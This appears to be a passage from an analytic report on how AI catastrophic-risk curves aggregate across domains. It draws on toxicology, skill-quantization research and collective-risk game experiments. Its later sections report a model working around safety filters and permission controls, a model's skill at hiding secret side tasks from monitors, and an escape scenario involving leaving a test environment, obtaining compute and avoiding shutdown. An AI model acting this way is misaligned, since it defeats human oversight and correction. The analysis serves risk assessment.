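A domain's actual harm can also rise gradually, because attackers, targets and defences vary. If 1,000 people would misuse a model and each needs a slightly different level of help, harm grows as more of them get enough help, even though each person goes from failing to succeeding at a single point. The arithmetic stays the same, but F_i(c) now describes the share of attackers whose threshold models have passed, rather than a single threshold whose location is unknown.

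Most domains probably have both sources of smoothness, and their variances add. In all three rows of the table below, biology has a central estimate of 60 and a total standard deviation of 10, so the expected-harm curve is the same. The last column shows the actual increase in harm between levels 55 and 65 if the central estimate is right.

| Standard deviation from ignorance | Standard deviation from variety among attackers | Actual harm added between levels 55 and 65 |
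|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 units, in one jump |
| 8 | 6 | 24 units |
| 0 | 10 | 15 units |

To fill in such a table, an analyst has to ask experts separately how unsure they are about the capability a typical attacker needs and how much that capability varies between attackers. An expert who answers "somewhere between 47 and 73" could mean either, and the two have opposite implications for how much warning the world would get. If attackers really do vary, the first and least harmful successes come early, and people can count them. In cybersecurity, much of the range probably reflects real differences between attackers. In biology, there may be very few serious attackers, and a smooth average over a handful of people would be a poor forecast.

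### The same sum in toxicology

Toxicologists have used this arithmetic for decades, with chemical doses instead of capability levels. They assume that each person can tolerate doses up to some threshold, and they call the spread of these thresholds a tolerance distribution. The share of people affected at a dose is the share whose threshold is below that dose. As Hattis (1999) explained, the more people's thresholds differ, the more gradually the share affected falls as the dose is lowered.

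The practical question was whether a population has any safe dose. For most effects other than cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that the body's defences create a threshold, and it set a reference dose thought to carry no appreciable risk. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) argued that thresholds in individuals do not guarantee one in the population. The council described three models:

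- Individuals have thresholds, but the population's risk rises in proportion to the dose from the very lowest doses, because the chemical adds to exposures and diseases that people already have.
- Individuals have thresholds, and the risk to the population falls to almost nothing at low doses.
- Neither individuals nor the population have a threshold.

The first model depends on both variety and background. If some people are already so close to illness that any extra exposure makes them ill, a small dose harms a few of them and a slightly larger dose harms a few more. The council cited fine airborne particles and lead, which researchers had found to cause harm with no apparent threshold.

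Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues objected in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (2011) that differences among people tend to "broaden, not linearize" the curve. Factors that affect sensitivity usually multiply, so a person made three times as sensitive by one factor and five times by another is 15 times as sensitive overall. Many such factors produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of people's thresholds follow a bell curve.

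Suppose, for example, that the median person tolerates 100 milligrams and one standard deviation is a factor of three. A dose of 10 milligrams then affects 1.8% of people. If risk fell in a straight line from there to zero, 1 milligram would affect 180 people in 100,000, but under the lognormal curve it affects between one and two. The population has no strict threshold because the risk never quite reaches zero, but at low doses the risk is far smaller than the straight line suggests.

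Rhomberg and colleagues also doubted the argument from background exposure. It requires that people vary continuously in how close they are to illness, with some on the very edge, and that the chemical affects the body at any dose, however small. They argued that neither condition should hold in general, because living bodies resist small disturbances.

Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009) had already answered an earlier letter from Rhomberg in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*. They argued that the choice of curve should reflect differences in susceptibility and exposure to other chemicals, as well as how the chemical works. They were defending a workshop where almost everyone preferred a straight line with no threshold, according to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*. Several participants also served on the council's committee, which makes their agreement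 weaker evidence. One of Rhomberg's co-authors worked for Dow Chemical, which also has an interest in the answer.

Rhomberg and colleagues are right on the narrow mathematical point that variety alone doesn't produce a straight line, and the council's second model allows for this. The two sides also agree that a straight line at very low doses wouldn't determine the curve's shape at higher doses.

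Only part of this dispute carries over to AI. A dose has a natural zero, but the zero of a capability index is arbitrary, and a curve that is straight against the index will generally bend if redrawn against pretraining loss. Whether the aggregate risk curve is straight therefore depends on the measure of capability. The question of whether some capability level is low enough to add no harm still applies, and the council's argument about background helps predict where such a level might exist. Cybercriminals already attack and often nearly succeed without AI, so even weak models can make some attacks succeed that would otherwise fail. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost no such background, so a range of nearly harmless models is more plausible there. Organisations also have something like the body's resistance, since spam filters, backups and spare staff absorb a small increase in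 attacks.

AI analysts could copy two habits from toxicologists. The first is to keep variety separate from uncertainty, as the council wanted assessments to do. In its example, 1 person in 10,000 is likely to be affected by 0.05 parts per million of a chemical in the air, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000. The share of people affected reflects the variety among them, and the interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. The second habit, from slides by Chiu (2020) on the World Health Organization's approach, is to state the severity of the effect as well. An AI version might read: "a model at level 60 enables 30% of would-be attackers to do more than $1 million of damage each, with a 90% interval from 10% to 60%".

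The second habit is to watch for variety that the data already include. Rhomberg and colleagues point out that a measured dose-response curve already reflects how people differ, so it makes little sense to widen it again for individual differences. Similarly, a cyber curve fitted to incidents caused by every kind of attacker already includes the differences among attackers.

Measurement error can also make a curve smooth. When researchers know people's exposure only roughly, they record some exposures as too low and others as too high, which makes a sharp threshold look like a slope. Capability scores have errors of several points, which can have the same effect. Suppose harm jumps at a true capability of 60, but models' true capabilities scatter around their measured scores with a standard deviation of 5. Average harm plotted against measured score would rise from 16% to 84% of its full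 height between 55 and 65, and an analyst might mistake this slope for real variety among attackers.

### The same sum inside a language model

AI researchers found a version of this puzzle in language models. A model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn many separate skills, which they called quanta, and that each skill is either learned or not. In their account, learning each skill lowers the loss by a small jump, and the many jumps add up to a smooth curve.

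In their theory, models learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequency follows a power law. The share of predictions that depend on skill k is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A prediction costs b units of loss before the model has learned the relevant skill and a units afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of:

L(n) = a + (b − a) × the share of predictions that need a skill beyond n

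That share shrinks roughly as n^−α. When α is 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about a quarter of the remaining reducible loss. The formula is the staircase sum with the sign reversed, since each skill subtracts a fixed amount of loss while each danger threshold adds a fixed amount of harm.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each task suddenly and at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language, predictions for most words and word pieces improved at several model sizes instead of one. This could be because each prediction drew on several skills, or because models learned some things gradually.

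Later work supports the basic picture, though the details are more complicated. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the loss of a small model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by loss alone showed when the model learned each digit position. Splitting the loss further, by the direction in which the model's weights were moving, also showed when it learned to carry a digit, a jump hidden in the overall curve.

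Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much summing smooths the curve. They trained a model on 64 simple tasks that appeared with different frequencies. Each task's loss fell sharply at a different time, but the fall in the combined loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task. When a task needed two skills, its loss fell halfway and levelled off after the model learned the first, then fell the rest of the way only after it learned the second.

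*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the original quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training. It proposes a "domino" alternative, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next. Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to study why some model designs learn more efficiently than others, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where developers are running out of new text.

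*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent contributions that add up. The researchers followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families. The models learned the tasks in a consistent order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and usually learned tasks that combined several skills after their components. The order was consistent only when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fixed accuracy, rather than a fraction of each model's own best score.

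This is the best evidence that separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve in practice, because researchers can watch each jump happen. It gives less reason to expect a smooth curve from danger thresholds. The artificial dataset had 500 tasks, and by the theory's formula, the most common one still made up about 35% of the examples. The curve was smooth because of the hundreds of rarer tasks, which have no equivalent among only four domains.

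A cyberattack or a virology project needs many skills at once, so a model may cross the threshold only when it learns the last missing one. If models learned dangerous skills in as consistent an order as simple ones, developers could watch for the component skills and get some warning. But Liu and colleagues studied models with at most 13 billion parameters on tasks such as changing a verb's ending or naming a country's capital, and nobody has yet shown that the pattern holds for skills near a danger threshold.

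## Checking whether the smoothness is real

A smooth aggregate risk curve can hide a jump in harm, so an analyst should check for five possible causes before trusting it. One domain may outweigh the others, or the thresholds may be related. An attack may have several stages that must all succeed, capabilities may be more dangerous together than apart, and safeguards may be holding back harm that would appear if they failed. In the four-domain example used below, the central estimates of the thresholds are level 40 for cybersecurity, 50 for persuasion, 60 for biology and 75 for autonomy. Passing them adds 20, 10, 40 and 30 units of harm, respectively.

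### When one domain dominates

Biology has the largest weight of any domain in the example. If its harm arrives all at once, the real curve has a jump of 40 units out of 100 at biology's threshold, and the expected-harm curve does not show it.

An analyst can check how much the curve depends on one domain by removing that domain and redrawing it. Between levels 50 and 70, where the curve is steepest, expected harm rises by 44 units with biology and by 17 without it, so the biology threshold accounts for more than half of the rise.

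The effective number of domains shows how evenly the domains share the harm better than a simple count does. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared severity weights. The weights in the example give 3.3, close to the maximum of 4. But under the assumption that made biology 97% of the combined total for biology and cybersecurity, the effective number for those two domains is 1.06, so adding cybersecurity barely changes the curve.

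How an analyst divides up a total can also make one part dominate it. Anterola and colleagues warn that common crime makes up most of their cyber estimate because of their modelling choices, so its large share isn't an independent finding. The check is therefore worth repeating with other plausible weights.

### Thresholds that move together

Estimates of different thresholds can share an error. If all four rely on the same capability index, and the index overstates what models can do in practice, all four thresholds are higher than estimated. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Capabilities tend to improve together, and a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

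This fault doesn't show up on the expected-harm curve, but it changes the chance that models have passed at least one threshold. At level 40, the chance that models have passed the threshold is 50% for cybersecurity, 25.2% for persuasion, 2.3% for biology and 1.0% for autonomy. If the thresholds are independent, the chance that models have passed at least one is 64%. If the thresholds are as closely related as possible, it falls to 50%, because models that have passed any other threshold have also passed the cybersecurity threshold. If models could never have passed two thresholds at once, it would be the sum of the four chances, about 79%.

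Since capabilities tend to improve together, the true figure is probably between 50% and 64%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that models have passed at least one threshold, but it isn't simply a cautious assumption, because it also understates the chance that they have passed several. At level 60, the chance that models have passed all four is 6% if the thresholds are independent and 16% if they are as closely related as possible. Expected harm is 52 units in both cases, but the standard deviation of harm rises from 23 to 30.

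A shared error makes all the thresholds arrive earlier or later, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer together. If the errors for cybersecurity and biology were identical, their thresholds would always be 20 levels apart. With unrelated errors, the two thresholds would have about an 11% chance of being within five levels of each other, in which case 60 units of harm would arrive almost at once.

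Four thresholds form six pairs, and nobody has measured how closely the thresholds in any pair are related. Jackson and colleagues caution that modeling such relationships can add so much new uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. Publishing the range from 50% to 79% is more honest than guessing six correlations.

### Chains and alternative routes

When every stage of an attack must succeed, the stages' chances of success multiply, which makes the threshold sharper. For an attack with five stages, raising each stage's success rate from 50% to 90% raises the whole attack's success rate from 3% to 59%.

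The warning sign is steady progress on parts of a task while the whole task remains out of reach. Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 fits this pattern. According to Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but the plans still scored poorly on feasibility.

A chain of stages can also mislead an analyst about where the threshold is. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the threshold for each has a central estimate of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, with independent errors. The attack becomes possible only when models pass the highest of the five thresholds, which averages about 72, with a standard deviation of just under 7. An analyst who used a typical stage's estimate for the whole attack would place the threshold about 12 levels too low and make the rise in risk look too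 gradual.

Alternative routes have a different effect because only one has to work. If each of three independent routes works half the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 87.5%. Anterola and colleagues use this formula both for obtaining a pathogen and for delivering it. The invented example below compares two five-stage attacks. The first has one route at each stage, and the second has three routes at two of the stages.

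| Chance that each route works | One route at every stage | Three routes at two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 10% |
| 70% | 17% | 32% |
| 90% | 59% | 73% |

As the chance for each route rises from 50% to 90%, the attack success rate grows 19-fold with single routes but less than eightfold with the alternatives, because with alternatives more attacks already succeed at 50%. Alternatives smooth the edge most when they need different levels of capability. Three routes that open at levels 50, 60 and 70 can make harm arrive in three steps, while routes that all open at the same level may only move the edge lower.

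Differences among attackers smooth the edge too. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each stage and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at the first stage is 50%, but about 30% of all five-stage attacks succeed, compared with about 3% if every attacker had a 50% chance at each stage. Anterola and colleagues allow for this in their biology model by estimating the stages separately for each class of attacker.

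Small errors also multiply along a chain of stages. Varying just two stages of a ransomware attack within plausible ranges gave an estimated chance of success anywhere from about 5% to 12%. In biology, the largest error may come from stages that nobody tests. The paper's list of biological indicators has no specific test for delivery, so a sharp improvement there could go unnoticed. The paper also cites a system that combines AI agents with smart glasses and robots to help with laboratory work in real time.

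### Capabilities that are worse together

Adding up the domains assumes that the harm in each one doesn't depend on the others. But suppose a model good at both persuasion and hacking could talk employees into giving it access and then take over their networks, causing 50 units of harm on top of the 30 that the two domains cause separately. This extra harm arrives only once models have passed both thresholds. By the central estimates, that happens at level 50, persuasion's threshold. The jump there would be 60 units instead of 10, the largest on the curve, even though persuasion is the domain that causes the least harm on its own.

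With a combined harm like this, the expected total depends on how closely the thresholds are related. At level 50, the chance that models have passed both thresholds is 42% if the thresholds are independent and 50% if they are as closely related as possible, so the combination adds 21 or 25 units of expected harm, respectively.

Four domains have 11 combinations of two or more, and tests of one domain at a time cover none of them. Evaluators can check for what those tests miss by giving a model a task that uses several capabilities and comparing the result with what the separate tests would predict.

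Autonomy can interact with every other domain, because faster AI research leaves less time to improve defences. If weaker defences lowered the central estimate of the biology threshold from 60 to 55, the expected biological harm at level 60 would rise from 20 units to 28, even though the model was no better at biology.

Research on loss of control covers how failures spread better than it covers which capabilities are dangerous together. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave out how capabilities combine, but they recommend studying whether a failure could cascade through connected AI systems and other infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues argue that testing capabilities in isolation can make the risk look too low or too high, because it leaves out attackers, targets and other AI agents. This is a good reason to distrust a simple sum of separate risks, but it doesn't show how far off that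 sum would be.

### Damage that builds up

A simple sum also assumes that society can withstand each new harm as well as it withstood the last. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions this assumption by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a single abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

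Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda makes public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage, just as one failed power station can overload the rest of a grid.

Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Each year, disruptions remove 15 units of this capacity and repairs restore 5. After seven years the country can absorb a shock of at most 30 units. After eight years its capacity is 20, and a shock of 30 causes collapse. A chart of the yearly damage would be flat at 15 units the whole time.

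Analysts could look for this fault by checking whether recovery from similar incidents is taking longer. They would also need to measure repairs, because if repairs restored 15 units a year, the country's capacity would never fall. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries but assumes the overall trend is downward. It gives no probability of collapse and leaves the level of the critical thresholds to other research, so it shows how collapse could happen but not that it is likely.

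Such a collapse would be hard to show on an aggregate risk curve, because it depends on past damage as well as what models can do now. More elaborate methods have trouble with it too. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks, which map how some factors influence others, can't directly represent feedback loops.

### One model, two risks

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 from the same model, so they fall at the same point on a scale of underlying capability. But their risks differ, because Fable has stronger safeguards and fewer people have access to Mythos.

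Fable could still be the riskier of the two. In the cyber estimates by Anterola and colleagues, a model that anyone can use with ordinary safety filters does more than 120 times as much harm as the same model restricted to vetted users, because many more criminals can reach it. That ratio is a guess about an earlier model, and Fable's safeguards may be much stronger than ordinary filters. But it is a good reason to consider who has access as well as what the model will refuse to do.

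Safeguards can also affect the capability score. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. If an analyst placed each version by its own score, Fable would look like a weaker model, although anyone who bypassed its safeguards would have the same model as Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair avoids this confusion by stating which version each test used.

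The first pair showed that risk can rise and fall within a month while the underlying model, and so its capability, stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone then found a way round the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on about July 1 with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

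To check for this kind of hidden cliff, an analyst can draw the curve with and without safeguards and measure the gap. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the harm at every capability level. Expected harm is about 5 units instead of 52 at level 60, and about 9 instead of 88 at level 80. If the safeguards failed completely, harm would jump by 47 units at level 60 and 79 at level 80. The possible jump grows as models improve, even though the curve with safeguards looks flatter and safer.

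### Whether loss of control outweighs everything else

The strongest case for a cliff is that permanently losing control of AI could be so much worse than any other harm that the other domains hardly matter. At the earlier exchange rate of $20 million per casualty, the deaths of all 8 billion people would count as $160,000 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of this each year would add $16 trillion to expected annual harm. That is more than 200 times the $67.9 billion estimated for cybersecurity, and almost seven times the $2.4 trillion for an epidemic that kills 10 million people.

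On these figures, loss of control outweighs the other two combined if the yearly chance of extinction is above about 1 in 65,000. Many people who worry about AI would put the chance far higher, and if we counted the loss of future generations, an even smaller chance would be enough. Biology could matter as much if an engineered pandemic could also end civilisation. Either way, a gradual rise in hacking and persuasion would do little to smooth the total.

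The risk curve shows expected harm, so a sudden catastrophe puts a cliff in it only if the chance of the catastrophe jumps at some capability level. This is true even of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Kasirzadeh, describes as "the decisive moment of human history". If the chance of one rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 over many small improvements in capability, the curve would be steep but would have no cliff.

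There are reasons to expect such a jump. An AI system trying to escape human control would probably have to get out of its test environment, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down. Because it would have to succeed at every step, its chance of escaping could rise sharply once it became reliable at all of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its own analysis, that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or can get enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Society could enter that state gradually, with no visible catastrophe until an AI system malfunctioned or turned out to have the wrong goals.

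One reason to expect a gradual rise in risk is that organisations give AI different permissions and monitor it more or less closely, so the same model would not become dangerous everywhere at once. Small failures have also come first, which gives developers a chance to respond before the stakes are higher. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission controls, among other things. The model was trying to finish a user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own. After the summer's cybersecurity incidents, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

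That warning could disappear as models get better at hiding what they do. The 5.1 system card ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Fewer detected incidents could therefore mean that models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection.

Loss of control probably outweighs the other domains for anyone who takes extinction seriously, so the smoothness of the four-domain sum shouldn't reassure them much. The evidence that the risk itself has a cliff is much weaker than the case for giving it that weight. Small failures have appeared gradually, but that doesn't establish how the chance of an irreversible failure will grow. An analyst should therefore draw irreversible loss of control separately from the total, once as a gradual rise and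 once as a cliff at an unknown level.

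## How the shape of the curve changes the incentive to cooperate

A developer deciding whether to hold back compares what it would give up with the harm its own restraint would prevent. Its decision depends less on the total harm than on how much the harm changes when one developer does a little more or less. That change can be enormous near a cliff in the aggregate risk curve but is always small where the curve rises smoothly. The shape of the curve therefore affects whether an agreement can hold without anyone to enforce it. A simple game can show the size of this effect, and economists have run similar games with people playing for real money, mostly to study climate negotiations.

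### A known cliff

Suppose ten developers each choose how much restraint to exercise. A unit of restraint could be a week of delay or some computing power left unused, and it lowers the developer's payoff by 1. If the ten exercise fewer than 100 units in total, AI crosses a danger threshold and each developer's payoff falls by 15.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 100, each developer can give 10. A developer that withdraws saves 10, but the total falls to 90 and it loses 15, so it ends up 5 worse off. No developer can gain by changing only its own choice, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. The agreement needs no added penalties because the loss of 15 already deters withdrawal.

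Giving nothing is also an equilibrium. If the other nine give nothing, a developer would have to give all 100 units itself to avoid a loss of 15. The developers face a coordination problem: each will do its share if it expects the others to do theirs. Talking helps because no developer has a reason to break a promise that all the others are keeping.

### A cliff in an unknown place

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Once the total is above 50, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the developer that gives it. The unit costs that developer 1, so each developer does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do. The ten developers together would gain 1.5 from the unit, so the coordination problem has become a prisoner's dilemma.

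With these numbers, the group loses little by failing to cooperate. The first 50 units add no safety, and giving all 150 units costs exactly as much as the losses it prevents. The group loses more if the threshold lies between 75 and 125. Giving 125 units would then cost each developer 12.5 and save it 15, leaving each 2.5 better off than if nobody acted. But a unit returns only 0.30 to its giver, so restraint still collapses.

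In general, the return to the giver is the loss divided by the width of the range. With a loss of 15, full restraint can hold only if the range is at most 15 units wide.

| Where the threshold may lie | Width of range | Return on one unit to its giver | Return to all ten | Can full restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 10 | 1.50 | 15 | Yes |
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 0.75 | 7.5 | No |
| 75 to 125 | 50 | 0.30 | 3 | No |
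| 50 to 150 | 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 | No |

The last row also describes harm that builds up gradually. If there were no threshold and every developer lost 0.15 for each missing unit of restraint, the return on a unit would be the same. Whether a curve is smooth because of ignorance or because attackers vary greatly affects how much warning the world gets, but it doesn't matter to a developer that weighs only its own expected gains and losses.

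The size of the loss matters as much as the width of the range. If each developer stood to lose 100 instead of 15, each unit of restraint would return 1 even if the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, and full restraint could just hold. Developers who believe that crossing the threshold could kill everyone, including them, might therefore cooperate even when they are very uncertain where it lies. The incentive is weaker for lesser disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and most of the harm from an epidemic or a cyberattack would fall on other people.

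### Four known steps

The danger can also come in four steps, as on the staircase. Suppose a total of 25 units prevents one harm, and totals of 50, 75 and 100 each prevent one more. Every developer would lose 3.75, a quarter of the original 15, for each harm that occurs.

If ten developers agree to give 10 units each in a single round and one withdraws, the total falls to 90 and only the last harm occurs. The developer that withdraws saves 10 and loses 3.75, so the agreement fails. This happens even though everyone knows where all four thresholds are and the four harms add up to the same total as on the cliff.

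No developer will give more than 3.75 units to prevent a harm that reduces its payoff by 3.75. Ten developers giving that much would reach only 37.5 units, enough for the first step but not the second. They can therefore sustain an agreement to give 2.5 units each, or 25 in total, but the other three harms still happen. Each step of a staircase does less damage than a cliff, but full restraint is harder to agree on.

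### One step at a time

The result changes if developers take the four steps in stages. At each stage, a developer gives 2.5 units to prevent a harm of 3.75, and the units it gave earlier no longer affect its choice. Dropping out would leave it worse off at every stage, so developers can keep cooperating through all four steps. By the end, each has given 10 units, which it would not have given in a single round.

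This works only if developers can't take back what they have contributed. They can't undo a delay that has already happened or a safety study they have paid for. But a developer that is keeping a finished model off the market can release it in a day, and the overhang makes doing so more tempting.

A staged agreement is also less likely to fail completely. If each of four stages independently has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time, but at least two succeed 97% of the time. A single agreement with an 80% chance of success prevents the same amount of harm on average, but has a 20% chance of preventing none.

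Stages don't solve the problem of uncertainty. If each step is equally likely to lie anywhere within its own range of 25 units, giving one unit has an expected return of 3.75 / 25 = 0.15, as before, so nobody gives. The four ranges laid end to end produce the smooth rise, and the incentive is equally weak throughout.

However, research could restore cooperation one step at a time. If tests narrowed the range for one step to 3 units, a unit given towards that step would return 1.25, and restraint on that step would be worthwhile even if the other three thresholds remained as uncertain as before. But the tests would have to be more precise, because the range for a step worth 3.75 can be at most 3.75 units wide, compared with 15 units for a single threshold worth 15.

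Less harmful domains require still more precision. The table below divides the loss of 15 among the domains using the severity weights from the earlier four-domain example, and assumes that preventing each domain's harm takes 25 units, or 2.5 per developer.

| Domain | Share of harm | Loss per developer | Widest range that allows cooperation | Can a stage hold if the threshold is known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
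| Cybersecurity | 20% | 3.0 | 3 units | Yes |
| Persuasion | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 units | No |
| Biology | 40% | 6.0 | 6 units | Yes |
| Autonomy | 30% | 4.5 | 4.5 units | Yes |

No developer would give up 2.5 units to avoid losing 1.5, so an agreement on persuasion fails even if everyone knows the threshold exactly. The agreement could hold only if preventing the harm took no more than 15 units in total.

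### Experiments with a known threshold

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the original experiment on this kind of game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Each person in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120 for climate protection, with each member giving €0, €2 or €4 a round. If the group reached the target, its members kept whatever they had left. If it failed, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Most groups failed, and only about half succeeded even when the risk was 90%.

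Only the 90% groups matter, because the others had little to gain from cooperating. Each person's fair share of the target was €20, which left them with €20. If nobody in a group gave anything, each person would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Cooperation therefore made people much better off at 90%, made no difference at 50% and cost them money at 10%.

In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated the 90% version without mentioning the climate. More than 65% of their 12 groups reached the target, and the rest came very close. In other groups, players didn't know which round would be the last, much as developers don't know how long they have before models become dangerous. These players gave more in the early rounds, but groups succeeded less often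 when the timing was most uncertain.

None of these players could talk to one another. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results in a similar game, even in culturally mixed groups, but did not affect committed free riders.

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put 400 German students into groups of ten, let them communicate, and varied what they knew. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 more costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group contributed too few. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

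When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had given far less than promised. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93% chance of losing. Average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77.

The students who didn't know the threshold also proposed a higher average target, 166 chips compared with 152 in the groups that knew it, and pledged slightly more. But 82% of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of the students who knew the threshold. An ambitious public commitment from an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that it will hold back.

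All ten groups avoided the loss even when its size was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. A fair share of 15 chips cost only €6, so restraint was worthwhile even if the loss was only €10. This result may not apply to AI developers who know where the threshold is but disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Estimates of harm from AI vary far more widely, and at the low end restraint might not be worthwhile.

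*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges, with 100 students for each, to find out how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would hold only if the range was narrower than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by €0.95. The €0.95 is the price of an expensive chip minus the €0.05 that its buyer gets back.

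| Possible threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third, every group lost. Cooperation therefore collapsed when the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as predicted. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges are identical to those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a replication. The evidence for where the collapse occurs comes mainly from the 20 groups with ranges of 10 and 20 chips.

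The limit of 15.8 chips is about a tenth of the 150 required. If the same proportion applied to AI, developers would have to know how much restraint they needed to within about 5% in either direction. Nobody knows any of the four danger thresholds nearly that well. But the proportion depends on the loss, and doubling the loss would double the range of uncertainty that developers could tolerate.

### When the harm is gradual

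Barrett and Dannenberg also tested gradual harm in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014) by removing the threshold for one set of groups. Each chip still paid everyone €0.05, but no sudden loss was possible. These groups gave an average of 49 chips, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* concludes that an uncertain threshold is worse for cooperation than a known one but better than none, and that warning negotiators of "dangerous" climate change has probably helped.

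The comparison between 49 and 77 supports this less than it seems to. The groups with an uncertain threshold also had more to lose, which may explain why they contributed more. Above 100 chips, each additional chip reduced their chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth another €0.15 to every player. To isolate the effect of a hidden threshold, an experiment would have to give both sets of groups the same expected losses at every level of contribution.

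A sharp threshold can also discourage cooperation if reaching it takes too many contributors. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, simulated groups of five in which the risk of losing everything fell, gradually or suddenly, as more members contributed. With a moderate target, players cooperated more when the fall was more sudden. When the target required all five to contribute, they cooperated most on an intermediate curve. A group with four contributors had a 38% chance of losing everything on that curve, while on the steepest curve it was almost certain to lose, so the four contributions achieved almost nothing.

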